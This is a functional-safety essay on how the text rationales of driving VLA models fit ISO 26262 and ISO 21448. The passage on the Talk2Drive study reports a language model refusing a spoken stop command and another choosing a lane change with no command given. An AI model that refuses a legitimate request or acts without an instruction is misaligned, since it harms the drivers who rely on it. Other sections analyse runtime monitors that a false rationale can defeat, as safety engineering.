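- The model never writes that the road is clear when a person is standing beside the lane.
- No text, true or false, delays braking beyond the limit.
- A separate pedestrian detector applies the brakes whatever the VLA writes or plans.

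A ban on false all-clears would assign ASIL D to the language itself, and the developers would need evidence about every scene in which the model might write one. A limit on the text's influence would put the requirement on the path decoder instead. Alpamayo 1.5 would probably exceed that limit, since a false all-clear led to a collision with a pedestrian near the kerb in all four simulator runs by Nguyen and colleagues.

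The separate detector looks most practical. ISO 26262 allows *ASIL decomposition*, in which developers give the same requirement to two sufficiently independent elements and may then develop one or both to a lower level. For example, they could develop the detector to ASIL D and the VLA under ordinary quality management. But the detector would have to be independent in practice, because if it used the same camera as the VLA, low sun could blind both.

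The example also shows what ISO 26262 does not cover. If a memory fault turned "pedestrian at kerb" into "road is clear", ISO 26262 applies. If the model didn't recognise the person, the sentence results from a performance insufficiency and falls under ISO 21448, which has no ASILs. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, so much of the analysis carries over. The developers would probably want the second detector in either case, but under ISO 21448 they would have to show that it brings the remaining risk below their acceptance criterion.

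### Five uses of the same sentence

When the path decoder reads the text, the text is an internal signal of the driving function, like a speed reading. ZVEI recommends protecting data that passes through less dependable software with checksums and plausibility checks. For example, a speed of 0 km/h is implausible 20 milliseconds after a reading of 100 km/h. A checksum would confirm that "road is clear" arrived unaltered, even if the statement was false. A plausibility check might catch a pedestrian who disappears from the text between one plan and the next, but not one the model never detected.

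Errors in a rationale can also be dangerous in either direction. In ZVEI's worked example, a steering lock must not engage while the car is moving, so a false speed reading of zero is dangerous, but a false reading above zero only leaves the steering unlocked. A rationale that wrongly says "road is clear" can lead the car into a pedestrian, and one that wrongly says "pedestrian ahead" can make it brake hard in front of a lorry.

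A *runtime monitor* is software that checks the system while the car is driving. It might read the rationale and veto the path if the text mentions a pedestrian and the path doesn't slow down. ISO 26262 would treat it as a safety mechanism, which is valuable because an accident then usually takes two independent faults. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* gives the typical case of one fault in a safety-related element and another in the mechanism that protects it. But one mistake is enough if the VLA misses the pedestrian at the kerb, writes "road is clear" and plans to keep its speed, because the text and path agree and the monitor lets the path through. When a single event makes several elements fail, exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* calls it a *common cause failure*. No monitor can catch this error from the rationale alone, so it needs information from a source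 that doesn't fail together with the path.

Text on a dashboard affects the car through its driver. Suppose the car needs a supervising driver, who reads "road is clear" and looks at the map for two seconds. In that time the car travels 28 metres, almost the whole distance to the pedestrian. ISO 21448 treats misuse as use in a way the manufacturer didn't intend. The driver is supposed to watch the road, so relying on the text instead is misuse, and it is foreseeable because the display makes it likely. The misuse is indirect because it removes the person who might have braked when the model missed the pedestrian, but doesn't cause the model's error.

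Such a display can also invalidate the car's ASIL. A supervised car is rated ASIL C instead of D for this hazard only on the assumption that its driver is attentive. If the display makes drivers less attentive, the rating may have to rise to D.

Drivers can't easily tell how far to trust a line of text. Digital instrument clusters already combine information from subsystems of differing dependability, according to Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems*. A rationale could appear next to the speedometer in the same typeface. Its wording may also depend heavily on the choice of model. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues, 2026) compares three language models on identical urban scenes with people nearby. The models differed systematically in how severe they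 judged the risk to be, when they raised it to high and what cause they gave. The experiment included no drivers, so it doesn't show how many people would believe the text or act on it.

A remote operator helps driverless cars that have got stuck. If the job is to read the car's account and decide whether it may proceed, relying on the text is the intended use, not misuse. A misleading sentence then exposes an insufficiency in the system, possibly in its specification. The operator should at least see the camera images, and permission to proceed shouldn't override a pedestrian detector.

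A stored rationale can't affect the journey on which the model wrote it, but it can affect later ones. If a crash investigator reads "road is clear", concludes that the model didn't see the pedestrian and retrains its perception, the real defect may remain in the path decoder. A safety case that counts correct sentences as evidence of good perception has the same weakness. Stored text can also become training material. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) extracts the car's behaviour from three seconds before to six seconds after a moment in a recorded drive. It then prompts several vision-language models for possible reasons and selects the one most consistent with that behaviour. It uses language only offline, as a source of training data, but a wrong reason could influence every car that receives the trained model.

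Finally, the software may delete the sentence as soon as the model has written it. Deletion makes the sentence harmless only if nothing has used it first. In an Alpamayo model, the path decoder has already used the stored record of the text by the time the software could delete it.

The table applies both standards to "road is clear" when a pedestrian is at the kerb. Neither standard contains such a table.

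| Use of the sentence | What it can cause | Requirement that follows | Governing standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path decoder reads it | Late braking or none | Limit the effect of false text, or brake through an independent detector | ISO 21448 if the model misjudged the scene; ISO 26262 if a fault corrupted the text |
| A runtime monitor reads it | The monitor accepts a dangerous path | Give the monitor a source that doesn't fail together with the path | ISO 26262 for faults in the monitor; ISO 21448 for what it can't recognise |
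| A driver or remote operator sees it | The driver looks away; the operator lets a stopped car proceed | Design the display so that nobody has to rely on the text; keep detection independent of the person's decision | ISO 21448; ISO 26262 if a fault leaves an old message on the screen |
| An investigator or a safety case uses it | A wrong repair, or an unsupported claim of safety | Show that the text reflects the real cause before using it as evidence | Whichever standard the evidence is meant to satisfy |
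| The software discards it | Nothing if it is isolated; otherwise a changed or late path | Prove that it can't influence the path | ISO 26262 for faults; ISO 21448 for false text without a fault |

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), includes an example classification scheme that offers another way to sort these uses. One axis is the *usage level*, which describes what the AI does. The last column below, which places the rationale in the scheme, is not from ISO/IEC.

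| Level | Meaning | Use of the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI in a safety-relevant system, with automated decisions possible | The path decoder reads it; a monitor reads it and can veto the path |
| A2 | AI in a safety-relevant system, without automated decisions, for example for diagnosis | A monitor reads it and only reports |
| B1 | AI used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | Engineers use stored text for training, repairs or the safety case |
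| B2 | AI used only in development, for a function that can't make automated decisions | None, because the finished function drives the car |
| C | AI outside the safety function, but with an indirect impact on it | A driver or remote operator sees it (a loose fit) |
| D | AI without any impact on the safety function, owing to sufficient segregation and control | The software discards it, once the developers have proved isolation |

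Each use needs its own level, because the same VLA may steer the car at level A1 while its stored text serves as a development aid at B1. Displayed text fits the levels worst. ISO/IEC ranks information for end users third among the steps for reducing risk, after inherently safe design and protective devices, but its report provides no methods for AI that informs end users. Level C is the nearest match, because ISO/IEC's example of it is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. If a driver trusts a displayed "road is clear" and looks away, the emergency brake has to act more often. BSI describes a proposed follow-up, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, with specific details on machine learning, but the series' scope doesn't mention information for end users either.

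The other axis is the *technology class*. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are only partly sufficient for Class II, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce risk as much as necessary. No such methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models are "more likely" to be in Class II or III, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which adopts the ISO/IEC text unchanged.

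A free-form rationale that the path decoder reads seems closer to Class III, because the properties of a safe sentence are hard even to list. Developers might bring it into Class II by restricting the model to a fixed list of statements that they could define and test one by one.

The scheme has no solution for Class III at levels A1 to C, but at level D the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards suffice for every class. A developer who can't show that the model's sentences are safe therefore has a strong incentive to declare them "log only" and claim level D.

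ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't use these levels and classes explicitly, but it notes that its guidance corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C. A discarded rationale would fall outside that guidance, provided the claim of isolation is true.

### Why "log only" needs proof

Part 9 of ISO 26262 sets criteria for elements with different ASILs to coexist in one system. According to the 2011 edition, as quoted by exida, interference occurs when a failure in a sub-element with a lower ASIL, or none, cascades into one with a higher ASIL and violates a safety requirement. ZVEI explains that without evidence against such interference, the software as a whole has only the integrity of its weakest element. Developers can build everything to the highest ASIL involved, which for a written rationale would mean developing the software that generates it to ASIL D. Otherwise they have to show *freedom from interference*,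 either by preventing the interference or by detecting it and keeping the car safe.

A rationale could cause interference through all three routes that ISO 26262 names: memory, timing and communication. It could overwrite the path decoder's data, which ordinary memory protection can prevent. It could also delay the path, because each word fragment takes about 1.75 milliseconds to generate at the speed NVIDIA reports. If the model generated 400 fragments instead of 40, the path would arrive 0.63 seconds later. That is almost half of the 1.3 seconds available at the kerb, and the vehicle would travel nearly nine metres in that time. A cap on the length of the text would limit this delay.

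Communication is harder, because the VLAs described earlier plan partly from the text. The developers would have to block the path decoder's access to the text, or have the model generate the path before the text. Even then, the text could influence the next path if the model reads its earlier sentences.

A convincing argument that a written rationale cannot affect the vehicle's path has to show from the design that no connection lets any text influence it. Deleting the text and getting the same path is not enough, because a false rationale can shift Alpamayo 1.5's path even though a missing one hardly does. Testing a sample of false sentences is not enough either, because a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^120 different texts of 40 words.

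The definition of freedom from interference may also be too narrow to cover false rationales. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, quotes it as the absence of cascading failures that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement, and wonders whether the wording is what its drafters intended. A model that works exactly as trained but writes a false rationale has arguably not "failed" under ISO 26262, because no fault has appeared. The rationale could then cause the car to steer into a pedestrian without any cascading failure. To cover ISO 21448 as well, a developer has to show that the content of the text does not affect the car's path, whether or not a fault produced the text.

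If the same network produces the written rationale and the driving output, training it to write better rationales can change how it drives, even if the two outputs are isolated from each other while the vehicle is driving. Developers have to test the driving again after such an update, whether or not anyone will ever read the rationales.

### Is the text only a by-product?

Some engineers may find it unnecessary to examine the rationale, because the brakes receive numbers and both standards define hazards by what the vehicle does. Any harm a sentence causes through the path decoder must appear in the path, so thorough tests of the path should reveal it without anyone reading the rationale. A validation target under ISO 21448, for example, counts hazardous behaviour and not the reasons for it.

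The deletion test by Manalu and colleagues gives this view some support. Requirements on the text could even do harm, because a team under pressure to produce acceptable text might end up with a model that is more persuasive but drives no better. Rewarding good reasoning alone made NVIDIA's research model less consistent.

This argument is right that the danger lies in the vehicle's movement, and it is a good reason not to judge a car by the text it writes. But older driving software doesn't send its list of detected objects to the brakes either, and engineers don't treat that list as a by-product. If the path decoder reads the text, tests of the path reveal a dangerous sentence only in scenes that lead the model to write it. Testers who know that the text matters can look for those scenes.

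The argument fails more clearly when something other than the path decoder uses the text. A false "road is clear" can disable the monitor that should have stopped a bad path, even if it doesn't change the path itself. A supervising driver may believe the sentence and look away while the car follows the same path. Test drivers trained to ignore the display would never reveal this problem, however many hours they drove. An investigator may also believe the sentence and repair the wrong component, which affects the path only in the next version of the software.

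A rationale that is only a by-product can also carry useful information. *When and How Severely* (2026) cites an earlier result from 15,968 cases in which researchers disturbed a driving model's sensor data. When the disturbance changed the model's explanation, the error in its path was 5.3 times as large as when the explanation stayed the same. This could happen even if the explanation had no influence on the path, because a degraded image can spoil both. *Lost in Fog* (2026) argues that explanations let engineers question and audit a model in ways they otherwise couldn't. But once engineers act on an explanation, a wrong one can mislead them, so it no longer counts as a by-product in the safety case.

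## Which weaknesses in the reasoning are functional insufficiencies?

A false rationale can contribute to a collision even if all the hardware and software in the car works as built. ISO 21448 covers that case, but under its definitions, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets out, a false sentence is only a potential functional insufficiency until someone shows that it can contribute to harm.

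ISO places specification insufficiencies both in the vehicle-level function and in individual elements, but performance insufficiencies only in the elements. A rationale is an output of one element, the VLA, so most of its weaknesses belong at the element level. But if a car is supposed to explain its actions to its driver and nobody specified what it has to explain, the specification insufficiency is in the vehicle-level function.

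### From a wrong sentence to a hazard

An output insufficiency connects a weakness in an AI element to what the vehicle does. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, give missed objects, "ghost" objects and wrong predictions of other people's movements as examples. They studied more than ten hours of public road-test video, comparing the street with what the car's own display showed. They classified wrong outputs rather than their causes, because an outsider can see that a traffic light is missing from the display but not why. Similarly, anyone with the camera images can check a sentence in a rationale against them.

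*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) applies the SOTIF chain from triggering condition to hazardous behaviour to AI-based driving. One of the simulator experiments by Nguyen and colleagues fits this chain, although they didn't describe it in these terms:

1. Alpamayo 1.5 has a tendency to report things that aren't there, perhaps because computer graphics look unfamiliar to it.
2. An empty suburban road in the simulator activates this tendency.
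3. The rationale mentions a speed bump or an animal, which is an output insufficiency in the text.
4. The path decoder, which reads the text, plans little or no movement. This is an output insufficiency in the trajectory.
5. The car gets stuck. On a real road, another vehicle could run into it from behind.

The link between the text and the path is usually the hardest to establish. The replacement test established it here, because the car finished the route once its text called for acceleration. ORION's path doesn't follow the meaning of its text, so the same false sentence in ORION would remain a potential insufficiency unless a person or a monitor relied on it.

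ISO/PAS 8800 supplements its causal model with a classification of errors by their safety impact. Applying either to a sentence extends it beyond its original use. This works best if developers treat the part of the VLA that writes the text and the part that generates the path as separate elements. Otherwise, the analysis shows only a bad path and not the false sentence.

### A catalogue of reasoning failures

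ISO 21448 does not list reasoning failures, so the table below applies the standard's two kinds of insufficiency to the ways a rationale can go wrong.

| Failure | Example | Kind of insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | "Slow down for the speed bump" on a flat road | Performance |
| Missed object | "Road is clear" with a pedestrian at the kerb | Performance, or specification if nobody required the text to mention the person |
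| Invalid inference | "Move into the merging car's lane to yield to it" | Performance |
| Self-contradiction | "The light is red and the light is green, so proceed" | Performance |
| Reversal between plans | "Nudge left", then "nudge right" a tenth of a second later in an unchanged scene | Performance, or specification if no requirement covers successive plans |
| Late output | A correct decision to brake that arrives after the last moment for braking | Performance, or specification if nobody set a time limit |
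| No definition of a correct rationale | Two testers disagree about whether a text may leave out a cyclist | Specification |

Late output can be a functional insufficiency, just as errors of content can. A model that reasons too slowly has limited calculation performance, which *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists as a performance insufficiency, alongside the limited range of a radar.

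Several rows allow both kinds of insufficiency because the same sentence can have different causes. UL's *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a model that fails to recognise an animal on the road because its training data contained no such animals. UL classes this as a specification insufficiency, since the developers had not specified the data completely. If they had specified and collected thousands of pictures of deer, and the model still missed one at dusk, that would be a performance insufficiency. The distinction affects the repair, because more pictures of deer won't help if the requirement to recognise deer already exists and the camera is too poor.

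### What would a correct rationale be?

A developer can't show that a rationale is wrong without a definition of a correct one. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, propose one in order to find out when a rationale is dependable enough for software to check the path against it. They call a rationale reliable only if it meets three criteria:

Reliable(c, o) = G(c, o) ∧ S(m(c), o) ∧ L(c, o)

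Here c is the rationale, o is what the model has observed, m(c) is the manoeuvre the rationale proposes, and ∧ means "and". G (grounding) requires that everything the rationale cites as a reason be accurate and visible in the images. S (action safety) requires that the proposed manoeuvre not make a collision unavoidable, seriously endanger others, leave the road or break a safety-related traffic law. L (logical coherence) requires that the rationale not contradict itself and that its reasons plausibly justify the manoeuvre.

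The grounding criterion requires the images to support what the text says, but it doesn't require the text to be complete. A rationale that mentions a slower vehicle ahead fails if the images don't show whether the vehicle is slower. But "Keep lane since the lane is clear" could pass with a cyclist close by on the right, as long as keeping the lane is safe. That seems sensible for checking the path, but less so for a dashboard, where a driver might assume there is no cyclist because the text doesn't mention one.

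NVIDIA's rules for the training texts also make omissions more likely. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, each text includes only the causal factors that motivate the driving decision, because the developers found that describing surroundings with no direct link to the car's behaviour did little to improve driving. A model trained on such texts will probably leave out a pedestrian who isn't affecting its plan. If developers give the model's text to a driver or a monitor that expects a full list of hazards, they have created a specification insufficiency, even though the model is doing what it was trained to do.

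### Most unreliable rationales misdescribe the scene

Yu and colleagues applied their criteria to 150 rationales that Alpamayo 1.5 generated while driving in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. The annotators saw each rationale, the camera images and the video up to that moment, but not the planned path, so a good path couldn't lead them to rate a rationale too highly.

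They judged 50 of the 150 rationales unreliable. Of these, 43 had a grounding failure, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent (some failed two criteria). In one example, the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, but the vehicle was in the next lane. In another, it proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was coming the other way.

So the model's errors were mostly in its descriptions of the scene, and only 4% of all the rationales drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Under ISO 21448, this suggests that developers should look for the causes of bad reasoning mainly where they look for the causes of bad perception. Reliability also varied greatly with the type of decision. The categories in the table overlap because a single rationale can state decisions about both speed and direction.

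| Decision in the rationale | Reliable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 61 of 75 | 81% |
| Keep a set speed | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 | 77% |
| Look for a gap | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Yield | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The result for lane changes is the most important because it rests on a reasonable number of cases. Sixteen of 42 rationales were reliable, and the 95% confidence interval, about 25% to 53%, is well below the 81% for lane keeping. To justify a lane change, a model has to determine which lanes exist, where they lead and whether a gap is large enough. But part of the weakness may come from the experiment. The researchers gave the model the same text prompt in every scene, so it apparently had no navigation instruction for the particular route. Rationales that cited the route were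 reliable in only 11 of 25 cases, possibly because the model was guessing the route.

The overall figure of one in three isn't an estimate for ordinary driving, because Yu and colleagues selected scenes to cover as many kinds of decision as possible, which gave difficult manoeuvres more weight than they have on the road. One annotator also labelled most of the rationales alone. A second annotator checked ten and agreed on nine, but in a separate set of hazardous scenes the two agreed about reliability in only 13 of 19 cases. If two people using the same written criteria disagree that often about hard cases, the criteria need more work before a developer can use them as a requirement.

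The annotators judged the planned path unsafe more often when the rationale was unreliable (8 of 50 cases, or 16%) than when it was reliable (9 of 100, or 9%). This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few unsafe paths it could easily be due to chance. Most of the unreliable rationales came with a path that the annotators considered safe, so on this evidence they are potential insufficiencies.

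### Why keyword matching gives harsher figures

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) report much worse results for the older Alpamayo-R1. They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded scenes, changing only the random numbers, and obtained 300 rationales, each with a path. "Overall reasoning fidelity" was 42.5%, which they describe as the text matching the scene less than half the time.

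That figure appears to be the average of two different scores. The first, 35.3%, measures whether the text mentions the right objects. The second, 49.6%, measures whether the path carries out the stated action, so it concerns reasoning-action consistency and not the scene.

For the first score, a program searched each rationale for keywords from ten categories of object and compared them with automatic labels of the obstacles nearby. It then calculated

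F = (objects both mentioned and present) / (objects mentioned or relevant)

where "relevant" depends on an object's position. Suppose there is a car ahead, another in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement, and the model writes "Keep distance to the lead vehicle." The sentence is true and gives the reason for the decision, as NVIDIA's training rules require. It mentions one of three relevant objects and scores 33%, close to the average that the researchers found. A score of 35% is therefore compatible with a model that mostly follows its training rules.

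The same problem affects the most alarming result, the 94 "missed pedestrians". A pedestrian counted as missed if the text didn't mention them, whether or not the model had detected them. The program treated everyone within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side as relevant, including people on the pavement whom the car had already passed. The simulator tests by Nguyen and colleagues are better evidence of a real weakness. In those tests, Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes failed to mention a pedestrian in its own lane, where the pedestrian clearly ought to determine what the car does.

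The action score has similar problems. To count as a stop, a path had to end at less than 0.5 metres per second. A car braking gently from 60 km/h, at 2.5 metres per second squared, needs 6.7 seconds to stop, so it would still be moving slightly too fast at the end of a 6.4-second path. A car that stops at a stop sign and then correctly drives on would also fail. These cases may explain some of the 37.9% of stated stops for which the program found no matching stop, although Mayumu and colleagues don't break the failures down this way.

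Keyword matching can also be more lenient. The program found invented objects in only 8.9% of the rationales it could check, whereas Yu and colleagues found ungrounded claims in 29% of theirs. The two studies used different models and scenes, but their methods also differ in what they can detect. The program accepted a "lead vehicle" if any vehicle was ahead and less than four metres to the side. A car in the next lane is often only about 3.5 metres away, so the program would have accepted the mistake that Yu and colleagues give as an example. The program also couldn't detect an invented red light, because the obstacle labels covered cars, people, trailers and trams but not traffic lights.

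An acceptance criterion based on this method would penalise harmless omissions and accept some dangerous invented details. The study also found that paths with low-fidelity text were on average 2.28 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 1.69 metres for paths with high-fidelity text. This difference deserves a follow-up. Difficult scenes probably worsen both the text and the path, but a poor rationale may still show developers where to look for insufficiencies.

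### Seeing an object without knowing whether it matters

A rationale can list real objects and still give the wrong reason for an action. For example, a car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian waiting beside the crossing and a parked car on the right. The car proceeds because the light is green. The pedestrian doesn't affect that decision yet, but would after stepping into the road. The parked car is irrelevant. If the model writes "slow down for the parked car", its rationale is grounded in a real object, but its inference is wrong.

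CausalDriveBench, the benchmark by Chembu and colleagues, contains 7,285 questions about these differences, based on recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. Some are about what is affecting the car now, and others are about what would change if, for example, the light turned red. Most are yes-or-no questions and the rest have four options, so guessing would give 45.8% correct answers. Of the thirteen models tested, NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason2 scored highest, at 70.6%, while Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 36.9%.

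Alpamayo 1.5 is built on Cosmos-Reason2, so it seems to have lost much of this ability during its training as a driver. However, a score below guessing needs some caution, because it suggests a systematic bias or trouble with the answer format. The researchers counted as wrong any answer their program couldn't recognise. A bias is plausible, since Alpamayo 1.5 did worse on questions about irrelevant objects (32.7%) than on questions about objects affecting the car (46.4%). The other driving models showed the same pattern on average, which the researchers interpret as a tendency to treat anything conspicuous as a cause.

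Under ISO 21448, this weakness matters if it makes the driving worse. Across the thirteen models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between correct answers and errors in the planned path (r = −0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 came eleventh on the questions but had the fourth-smallest path error. With only thirteen models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The path errors also come from recorded scenes in which the human driver's response was known. A model could copy that response in familiar traffic without understanding its cause, and go wrong when the cause is absent. The poor answers therefore justify searching for hazardous scenarios, but they don't identify any.

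### Contradictions and reversals

*Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds that a reliable driving assistant should give consistent responses based on reasoning about how the observed scene develops over time. A driving VLA could fail to do this within a single rationale or from one plan to the next.

Contradictions within a rationale seem to be uncommon in Alpamayo 1.5, since Yu and colleagues found only six incoherent texts of any kind. Variation between rationales for the same scene is much more common. When Mayumu and colleagues changed only the random numbers, the rationale changed in 88 of 100 cases. The rationales must actually disagree less often than that, because "slow down for the lead vehicle" and "keep distance to the lead vehicle" are different texts that can describe the same driving.

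Real reversals could be dangerous even if every rationale is acceptable by itself. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the middle of a wide road, with room to pass on either side. "Nudge left" and "nudge right" are both grounded, safe and coherent. A model that makes ten plans per second and alternates between the two will steer a little each way and continue towards the van. A test that scores one plan at a time would not detect the problem. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Mayumu and colleagues counted such reversals, so their results don't show how often they occur.

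A requirement against all reversals would be a mistake, because the model has to change its stated direction when the scene changes. The developers would need a requirement closer to "the stated direction stays the same unless a relevant object has appeared, moved or disappeared", and would have to define "relevant". Omitting such a requirement would be an insufficiency of specification, and would prevent their tests from finding any related performance insufficiency in the model.

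### Delays of seconds and a refusal to stop

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a different role. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by voice. The program Whisper turns speech into text, a language model interprets the text, and the system runs a short script that would operate the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to each of four general-purpose models, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park.

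| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance at 50 km/h during the average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 25 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 43 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 51 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105.1 s | 243 m |

During the longest delay, a car at 50 km/h would travel almost one and a half kilometres.

The models also made content errors. When a researcher said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with that request. In another case, Whisper returned an empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 then selected a lane change to the left. This is arguably worse than the refusal, because the system chose to change lanes without receiving a command.

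Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a problem of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 describes as behaviour in line with human values and the intent that people expect of the system. Under the simpler classification in ISO 21448, the refusal exposes a specification insufficiency if the developers never required the model to accept every command to stop, and a performance insufficiency if they did. The classification is harder when a carmaker buys the model, because another company trained it to refuse certain requests for reasons unrelated to driving, and the carmaker may not know which ones.

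GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the other three models all chose to stop. The researchers present their experiment as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do, and 30 commands per model are too few for such an estimate. They make a stronger claim about latency, concluding that models with built-in or optional chain-of-thought reasoning are "entirely unsuitable for automotive contexts".

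Their evidence doesn't support such a general conclusion. They tested one reasoning model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and abandoned a test of a second because it was too slow. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a latency of 99 milliseconds for a model that also reasons in words before it drives. That model is much faster because it runs on a computer in the car, needs no speech recognition and writes only about 40 word fragments. The commercial models in the Talk2Drive test had to send their answers over the internet, and a general-purpose reasoning model may write thousands of fragments before it answers. The delays are a weakness of those systems' design, not of reasoning in language as such.

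Slow answers are still a valid concern, because a long rationale delays the path. Dinh, Khan and Salim (2026) work on reducing this delay in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*. Speculative decoding, named in the title, is a common technique in which a fast process guesses several words ahead and the full model checks them together. At ten plans per second, Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds leave one millisecond to spare, less than one extra fragment takes.

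Missing that deadline once would hardly matter, since the car can follow its previous path for another tenth of a second. The safety limit depends on how soon the car must react to events on the road. In the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb, full braking had to begin within 1.3 seconds. If the pedestrian steps out just after the model has taken in its images, the model must finish its current plan before making one that accounts for the pedestrian, so both plans must fit into the 1.3 seconds. At NVIDIA's reported speed, that allows about 350 fragments per plan, even if the brakes respond instantly.

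A typical rationale of 40 fragments is far below this limit, so Alpamayo-R1 seems fast enough on average. But it might still occasionally write one of 1,000 fragments, perhaps in a crowded scene, where it has the most to describe in the least time. A cap on length would prevent this, but the developers also have to specify what the car does when the model reaches the cap. Unless they specify both, the system has a specification insufficiency, even if every plan arrived on time in testing.

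## What conditions trigger a reasoning failure?

If a low sun washes out the camera image and the driving model misses a pedestrian, the low sun is the triggering condition. ISO (2022) defines the term as a "specific condition of a scenario" that sets off a hazardous reaction.

Low sun can also lead a model that reasons in words to write "road is clear", but such a model can fail in perfect light too. Suppose a lorry on a motorway is carrying traffic lights to a building site. The camera image is sharp and the model recognises the traffic lights, but it then writes "The light is red, so I will stop." The triggering condition is a familiar object in a place where it doesn't have its usual meaning.

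The triggers of a false rationale fall into three groups, which are not part of ISO 21448:

| Group | Examples | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Low sun, fog, darkness, camera noise | The image loses information that the model needs |
| Semantic | An unusual sign, an unclear right of way, a rare combination of ordinary objects | The image contains the information, but the model misinterprets it |
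| Internal | The wording of an instruction, the random numbers used to choose words | The same scene leads to a different text |

ISO 21448 analyses triggering conditions under two headings, one for planning algorithms and the other for sensors and actuators. A rationale both describes the scene and proposes a manoeuvre, so its triggers can belong under either heading. Triggers can also combine, for example when fog hides a lorry but not the traffic lights it is carrying.

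### Sharp images with a misleading meaning

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) collects 112 semantic conditions, 42 of them derived from documented incidents. The incidents include robotaxis that interfered with firefighting, an automated vehicle that passed a school bus showing its stop signal, and a failure on a flooded road linked to a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

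A car may mistakenly react to something harmless that looks like a hazard, such as brake lights in a video billboard advertisement. It may also ignore a hazard that looks harmless, such as a fire hose across the lane that resembles flat debris. Making the model more cautious about unusual objects will probably reduce the second kind of mistake but increase the first.

An unclear right of way differs from both, because there may be no single correct rationale. If two cars reach a junction together and one driver makes a vague gesture, "yield" and "proceed" could both be reasonable. Carvalho and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between their language models to this kind of ambiguity in the evidence, and less to individual models' mistakes. The developers have to specify what the car does when priority is uncertain, because better image recognition won't resolve the ambiguity. If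 they haven't, the scene exposes an insufficiency of specification.

### Can wording or chance be a triggering condition?

Fog and billboards are clearly conditions of a scenario. The internal group is harder to classify, and the answer seems to be different for wording than for chance.

A passenger's instruction fits the definition of a triggering condition fairly well. According to ISO, a scenario can include goals, and a scene can include aspects of the vehicle and the system as well as the surroundings. ISO also counts direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway function in a city, as a potential triggering condition, so it would be odd to exclude a badly phrased request. The developers' fixed prompt is different because it is the same in every scenario. If it causes false rationales, it is a design defect that some scenario exposes.

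The wording of an instruction can affect whether a model carries it out. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models in the CARLA simulator on pairs of opposite but feasible instructions in the same scene, such as "turn left" and "go straight", with each pair phrased in three equivalent ways. No model carried out both instructions of any pair under all three wordings. However, the models usually failed one of the two instructions regardless of wording, and the test used a single random seed, so it can't fully separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. *ICR-Drive* (2026) also tests reworded instructions in simulation, where a small misinterpretation can grow into a wrong route or a traffic violation.

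Random sampling fits the definition of a triggering condition badly. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually draws one at random, so the same scene can produce a true sentence in one run and a false one in the next. It is more useful to treat the model's tendency to write false sentences as the insufficiency, and the scene as the triggering condition that determines how often this happens. The random number could arguably count as part of the scene, since ISO allows a scene to include aspects of the system such as tyre pressure. But engineers identify triggering conditions to test them, design around them or keep the car away from them, and they cannot keep a car away from particular random numbers.

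A scene that only sometimes leads to a false sentence needs repeated testing. If the false sentence appears in 5% of runs, a single test will miss it 95% of the time, and testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. On the road, a model that makes ten plans per second would write 30 rationales during a three-second approach. If errors were independent, at least one rationale would be false in 79% of approaches. One false sentence may do no harm if the next plan corrects it. But successive images of the same scene are nearly identical, so false sentences probably recur across consecutive plans, and testers should record how long each one persists.

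Developers can remove the randomness from a language model's output by always selecting the most probable next word. This makes tests repeatable, but the model will be wrong every time in any scene where a false sentence is slightly more probable than the true one.

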